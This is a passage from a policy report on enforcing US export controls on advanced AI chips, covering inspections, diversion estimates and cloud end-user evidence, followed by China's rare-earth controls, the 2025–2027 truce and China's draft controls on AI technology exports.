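BIS would need staff to investigate failed checks. The Trump administration has asked Congress for $450 million for BIS in the 2027 financial year, more than twice the roughly $191 million BIS had in 2024. That money would also have to cover every other controlled product, from machine tools to missile parts. Avellar and Grunewald expect BIS to remain short of resources even if Congress approves the request.

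In 2023 BIS had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. It made more than 1,000 end-use checks worldwide that year, for goods of every kind. It is not established how many officers BIS now has in the region or how many data centres they inspect each year. If Malaysia's government consented, an officer who visited one project a week would need more than two years to visit all 117 of the country's approved data centre projects.

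On a visit, inspectors compare the serial numbers on the equipment with those on record. But BIS's records mostly list what suppliers shipped over the years, not what should be in a building today. BIS requires inventory logs from one class of specially approved data centres but not from most others.

Smugglers can also deceive inspectors. According to Avellar and Grunewald, prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that the smugglers sent the real servers to China, then displayed non-working replicas with real-looking labels and serial numbers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that the company submit its representatives' names and credentials in advance, and that inspectors verify them on arrival and test whether the machines run.

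They also suggest an alternative that needs no visit. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a US embassy or similar office. The chance of catching a missing chip depends on the share that is missing and the number requested:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − share missing)^(number requested)

If 5 per cent of a site's chips are missing, a request for 60 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If 50 out of 18,000 are missing, the case put to Nvidia's general counsel, the same request has about a 15 per cent chance, and BIS would have to request more than 1,000 chips to reach 95 per cent. The method can therefore detect large thefts but is of little use against small ones. Removing a single processor is also harder in the newer racks, where several share a board.

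Avellar and Grunewald rate mail-in checks as highly effective, while CSET's researchers think they are not secure enough. One of the CSET researchers, Jacob Feldgoise, told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that only signal-delay checks and physical inspections met all their criteria. In the more than 10 million scenarios they simulated, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than delay checks. That is a strong result for a model, but nobody has tested it on real smugglers. CSET also warns that the shortcomings of location checks have received too little attention.

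### How many chips are diverted?

Jensen Huang, who said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion, told senators in December 2026 that he believed it was happening, according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026). The dispute now is about how much. The published figures use different units and periods:

| Estimate | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS, a Washington think tank | 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips; median 140,000 |
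| Estimate cited by Tavenner | 2024 and 2025 | More than 450,000 chips |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | The equivalent of 660,000 H100s |
| Juniewicz, from trade data | 2024 and 2025 | About $3 billion of chips, through Malaysia only |

Most estimates of how many chips have been smuggled start with the ten or more schemes that prosecutors and journalists have uncovered, then guess how many remain hidden. The total depends more on that guess than on the evidence. Suppose the known schemes involved 50,000 chips. If those are half of all smuggled chips, the total is 100,000, but if they are only a tenth, it is 500,000.

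Trade statistics offer a separate check. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smugglers have good reason to hide shipments from Malaysian customs but less reason to hide them from Chinese customs, because the imports break American rules, not Chinese ones. At Megaspeed's price of $245,000 for an eight-chip H100 server, the gap would be about 100,000 chips. Some of the gap may be innocent, because countries often record the same trade differently and not every server contains AI chips.

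*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for the research group C4ADS, uses Chinese government records, trade data and company filings to trace the routes chips take. These sources point to purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia, among other routes. Unlike a national total, such records can help BIS choose where to send its few inspectors.

### The right place and the wrong user

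Location checks would not have flagged the 2,304 Blackwell chips that INF Tech used from Shanghai, because the chips were in Jakarta, where Indosat had said they would be. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives a similar example of a server in Singapore that could be used by an American company or by an intermediary with ties to China. Since November 2026, whether a supplier needs a licence can depend on which of the two is using the server, but a location check based on signal delay would give the same result for both.

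The bill's record of end users may not help much either. Export law normally treats the company that receives and uses the goods as the end user. For a rented server, that would usually be the data centre. Unless Commerce defined the term more broadly, the record could list Indosat and leave out INF Tech.

BIS would have to look at other evidence, most of which belongs to the data centre or its customers:

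| Evidence | What it can show | What it can miss | Who would hand it over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer records | Who signed the contract and who pays | The company behind a reseller or front | The data centre and any resellers |
| Usage logs | How many chips each account used, and when | Who controls the account, and what the work was for | The data centre |
| Ownership registers | Registered owners and directors | Nominees and offshore parents | The customer or the host government |
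| Independent audits | Whether the records match one another and the equipment | A false story that all the records support | The auditor, with the data centre's cooperation |

Customer records are the obvious place to start. The identity checks that BIS proposed for American cloud companies in 2024 would have produced such records, but their usefulness depends on what the operator asked.

Usage logs are harder to fake over a long period because they have to agree with electricity use and bills. They are also directly relevant to the November rule, which limits how much computing power Chinese customers have at once. To check compliance, an auditor needs to see how many chips the customer had at each time, which a monthly bill doesn't show. For example, a charge for 500,000 chip-hours could mean about 700 H100s running all month, which is below the threshold of 12 million TPP, or 3,000 running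 for a week, which is almost four times the threshold.

Avellar and Grunewald propose that cloud companies use such logs to add up each customer's computing and report the total twice a year. They published the idea before the November rule, as something BIS might need if it began to regulate cloud services. They also point out that a customer can divide its work among several providers, so the providers would have to share information, as banks do to detect fraud. Competing providers may be reluctant to reveal their customers to one another.

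Logs contain little information about what chips are used for, so they would do little to help enforce the exemption for recommender systems. Checking whether a customer's declared business fits its use of chips is easy, but Avellar and Grunewald rate that method's effectiveness as low because a front company can claim to be in any business.

BIS can demand sales records from exporters and make reporting a condition of a new licence. But an operator whose chips arrived years ago without a licence has not agreed to report, and local privacy law may restrict what it can disclose. It might still cooperate to protect its supply of new chips. Independent auditors could do much of the checking, but BIS has no system for accrediting them, and an auditor chosen and paid by the data centre would have a reason to overlook problems.

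The customer file, company register and logs would not have led an investigator to the developer in Beijing that rented 300 servers in Malaysia. The customer file would have named a company in Kuala Lumpur, the register would have listed three Malaysian directors and an offshore parent, and the logs would have shown one account making heavy use of about 2,400 chips. The data centre's managers knew who the developer was, because they had asked it to work through a Malaysian company. BIS would have had to rely on them for evidence that they had a reason to withhold. A list of visitors might have been more useful, because four of the developer's engineers had flown in from Beijing to load the data.

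## China's controls on goods made in other countries

On 9 October 2025 China's Ministry of Commerce announced that foreign companies would need its permission to sell one another their own products if those products contained Chinese rare earths or depended on Chinese rare-earth technology. Rare earths are 17 metals that manufacturers use in small amounts, notably in strong magnets. China refines more than 90 per cent of them, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). This gives China a hold over magnets similar to the one American companies have over chipmaking.

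### What the Chinese rules covered

MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) lists seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and products made from them. The products are certain magnets, parts and modules containing those magnets, and "sputtering targets", the blocks of metal that chipmaking machines use to coat wafers. A foreign company would need a permit to export an item to any country except China in three cases:

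- The product contains listed Chinese rare earths worth at least 0.1 per cent of its value.
- Its maker used Chinese technology for mining, refining or recycling rare earths, or for making magnets.
- The item itself comes from China.

The first two tests work much like the American de minimis and foreign direct product rules, as the law firm Jones Day points out in *China imposes extraterritorial export control measures over rare earth items* (2025). But the Chinese threshold is 0.1 per cent of a product's value, while the usual American threshold is 25 per cent. A $150 hard drive would reach the Chinese threshold if its magnets contained 15 cents' worth of dysprosium.

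The technology test has no minimum value. CSET's English translation also requires the goods to contain Chinese rare earths, but the Chinese text requires only that the technology was used, as the law firm Squire Patton Boggs correctly explains in *China expands export control on rare earth minerals and more*. A magnet made with the technology in Estonia from Australian ore could therefore need a Chinese permit.

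The ministry would normally refuse permits for foreign military users, and for companies on its own control lists and their subsidiaries owned 50 per cent or more. It would decide case by case if the goods were for any of these uses:

- developing or making logic chips of 14 nanometres or smaller, or memory chips with 256 or more layers
- making the equipment or materials for such chips
- developing AI with potential military uses

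The ministry said foreign organisations had been passing Chinese rare earths on to military users since it introduced its first rare earth controls in April, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *China expands export control*. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) objects that the rules cover many commercial goods regardless of military use. That is true, but American chip controls also cover civilian buyers.

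### A motor made in the Netherlands

Suppose a Dutch company makes a motor that positions wafers inside a chipmaking machine. The motor sells for €20,000 and its magnets contain €30 of Chinese dysprosium:

30 ÷ 20,000 = 0.15 per cent

This exceeds the threshold, so under the October rules the company would need a Chinese permit to send the motor to a factory in Taiwan. If the factory makes 5-nanometre chips, the ministry would review the application case by case. With only €15 of dysprosium, the share would be 0.075 per cent and the content test would not apply.

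If the company sold the motor to a Dutch toolmaker instead, it would not need a permit, because the notice requires one only for exports. It would still have to give the toolmaker a declaration that states the share of Chinese rare earths and passes on the obligations. The American rules are stricter on domestic sales, since they also cover transfers within a country.

The toolmaker might then build the motor into a €200 million machine. The machine would need to contain €200,000 of the listed rare earths to reach the threshold, and it probably contains far less. So under the content test, the toolmaker could send the machine to Taiwan without a permit but might need one for a spare motor a year later, which could cause serious delays.

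An anonymous source cited in Geopolitechs' *China's new restriction on rare earths* said ASML was preparing for disruption and lobbying the Dutch and American governments for alternatives. The company already needed Dutch permission to sell some machines to China, and would now also need Chinese permission to sell some parts to almost anyone else.

Like BIS, China's ministry could not inspect a Dutch factory without Dutch consent. Its main sanction would be to cut off Chinese exports to the factory's owner, which would work only while the owner needed Chinese material.

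### The 50 percent rule and the truce

Ten days before China's announcement, BIS greatly extended the Entity List. Until then, a listing generally did not cover a company's separate subsidiaries, so BIS had to add Huawei's affiliates by name. From 29 September 2025, the restrictions also applied to any company in which listed organisations together held at least 50 per cent, as the trade law scholar Cui explains in *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls*. If one listed company owned 30 per cent of a Malaysian firm and another owned 20 per cent, the restrictions covered the firm even though neither owner controlled it alone.

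The Chinese law firm Han Kun (2025) describes China's rules as a systematic response to American ones and links their 50 per cent test directly to the BIS rule. The timing supports this account, but China had created the legal basis for controlling foreign-made goods a year earlier. The BIS rule therefore probably explains when China announced its rules better than it explains what they contain.

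President Trump responded to China's announcement by threatening an additional 100 per cent tariff. He and President Xi Jinping met in South Korea at the end of October, and each side suspended its new measures for a year. China also agreed to issue general licences for rare earths and several other minerals to American users and their suppliers, according to Squire Patton Boggs.

BIS's 50 percent rule had been in force for six weeks, but China suspended its notice on 7 November 2025 (ChemRadar, 2025), more than three weeks before the two tests for foreign-made goods were due to take effect. So nobody has seen how the ministry would apply those tests.

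Both governments kept their older controls. Chinese exporters still need a licence for the seven rare earths that China restricted in April 2025, including dysprosium. China can still hold up the Dutch company's supply at the border, but it does not currently control where the finished motor goes. The American headquarters test still applies to AI chips, so suspending the 50 percent rule made little difference to them. The suspension mattered more for products like hard drives and network switches, which an unlisted subsidiary can usually buy without a licence.

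When the truce's first year ended in November 2026, both governments extended it by just two months. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) keeps the 50 percent rule suspended until 10 January 2027. China suspended its October 2025 measures until the same date, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). It also extended its suspension of export restrictions on 16 American organisations, a step that Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) attributes to the eighth round of trade talks. Unless China extends the suspension again, its tests for foreign-made goods will take effect for the first time on 11 January.

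### China's draft controls on AI technology

Both sides kept writing new rules despite the truce. On 16 October 2026 China proposed adding 40 technologies to its catalogue of technologies that are banned from export or need an export licence. China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) counts 23 of these as AI technologies, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing.

The core technology of a large model would need a licence if the model meets any one of three conditions, according to an article in a Chinese news magazine, Rong (2026), *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*:

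- training took at least 10²⁶ operations
- the model has at least 2 trillion weights
- its capabilities rank among the world's top ten

The first figure is the one BIS used for model weights in the AI Diffusion Rule. Both governments also exempted published weights. Rong says that DeepSeek's V4-Pro ranks in the top ten but would be exempt because DeepSeek has published it. The restriction would cover Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, a closed model with more than 2 trillion weights. BIS repealed its own control on weights a month after China proposed this one.

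The draft also covers the design of AI chips and the fast links between processors in large clusters, according to *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, an article by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to Chinese state television. The draft would ban some exports outright, such as models trained on what China classes as "core data" and technology for generating malicious software with AI.

Companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since the day of the announcement, including exports already under way. They must also register if a foreign party takes control of the technology's owner. Rong connects the draft to Manus, a developer of AI agents that moved its headquarters and main staff from China to Singapore in 2025. Meta agreed to buy Manus that December for $2 billion to $2.5 billion, but China blocked the sale in April 2026. The American headquarters test might treat such a company as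 Singaporean after the move. China is concerned with where the technology came from, so moving the headquarters would not by itself exempt the company from China's controls.

Yuyuan Tantian reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had both completed registration within a week. This suggests that leading companies can manage the temporary procedure, though registering an export is easier than getting a licence for it. The Straits Times opinion column *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing has not yet cut off exports but is showing that it could.

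### Using a model and using a chip

China's controls on AI models apply to the transfer of technology out of the country. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that installing a restricted model abroad would count as an export, but letting foreigners use it through a website, app or programming interface would not. A Chinese company that installs the model in its own cloud abroad could get an automatic licence, according to the commerce ministry's answers in CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026).

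Suppose a developer in Hangzhou has a closed model above the thresholds and wants to serve customers in Japan. The table compares what China's draft would require for the model with what the United States requires for new advanced chips to run it.

| Where the model runs | Chinese licence for the model? | US licence for the chips? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's data centre in China | No | Yes |
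| The developer's own data centre in Japan | Yes, but automatic | Yes |
| Servers rented from a Japanese company | Yes; automatic only if they count as the developer's own cloud | Yes, above 12,000,000 TPP |
| A Japanese customer's own servers | Yes | Generally no |

The two sets of rules thus give the developer opposite incentives. Keeping the model in China is easiest under Chinese rules, but American chips are hardest to get there. The American rules are easiest to meet if the Japanese customer owns the chips, but the developer would then have to send its model abroad.

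China's treatment of online access resembles BIS's 2009 position on cloud computing. BIS has since begun to consider remote users when it licenses chips, but China is not proposing a similar control on who uses a model.

There is a reasonable technical argument for the difference. A customer who rents chips can train a model and take the weights home, while one who sends questions to a model receives only answers. But that customer can still gain some of the technology by training another model on the answers, as American developers accuse Chinese developers of doing. China would face the same problem if its models were better.

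China also has a commercial reason not to require licences for online access. Chinese developers earn money from foreign users, so the requirement would hurt the companies China wants to support. The United States has less to lose from restricting computing rentals in Malaysia or Japan, because much of the cost falls on the foreign owners of the data centres.

### Can wide controls survive retaliation?

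The 2025 truce is fairly good evidence that China can stop a particular expansion of American export controls. BIS suspended the 50 percent rule within weeks of China's announcement. The American tariff threat makes it harder to say which government forced the other to retreat, but neither was willing to accept having both sets of rules in force at once.

China's leverage has not completely stopped American controls from expanding. The restrictions on chips, memory and tools stayed in place, and BIS issued its remote access rule a week after extending the truce. China still extended its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States on 24 November, five days after that rule took effect. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that the suspension now ends on 27 January 2027 and that the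 ban on sales to American military users remains.

China may have been waiting for the January deadline, or it may have considered the remote access rule less harmful than the 50 percent rule, which covered subsidiaries in every industry. China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) reports that Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, had warned in October that the United States might retaliate for China's AI draft. The Commerce Department had been working on the remote access rule for a long time, although the rule could look like that retaliation.

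The two countries also depend on each other unequally. A shortage of magnets can stop a factory within weeks. Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week in May 2025 because it was short of magnets, a month after China's first rare earth controls. A Chinese AI developer that cannot get new Nvidia chips can keep using its old ones, so American controls act more slowly. China can therefore do more damage in a short dispute, even though rare earths are worth far less than the products they go into.

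That advantage should shrink as other countries build their own supply. The Australian company Lynas began producing dysprosium in Malaysia in 2025, and the US Defense Department agreed that July to invest in the American producer MP Materials. Toolmakers may find it easier than carmakers to switch, although finding any supplier is difficult. If dysprosium from outside China cost ten times as much, the €20,000 motor would cost €270 more to make, a small increase for its buyer.

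China is trying to slow other countries' efforts to build their own rare earth supply chains. Han Kun notes that one of its other October 2025 measures covered equipment and chemicals for processing rare earths, and another restricted the technology. The United States did much the same when it restricted both high-bandwidth memory and the machines for making it. MP Materials developed its California mine in 2017 with help from a Chinese company, Shenghe Resources, according to The Asia Business Daily's *A Closer Look at China's Ministry of Commerce Announcements*. Baskaran, an analyst quoted there, expects China to keep considerable influence until countries like the United States have their own supply chains, which will take time.

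American leverage is also shrinking, as CXMT's progress in memory chips suggests, but advanced processors are probably harder to replace than refined metals. The United States may therefore be able to keep its main chip controls longer than China can keep its advantage in rare earths. Until the new refineries and magnet factories are running, though, each broad expansion of the American rules risks a shortage in industries unrelated to AI.
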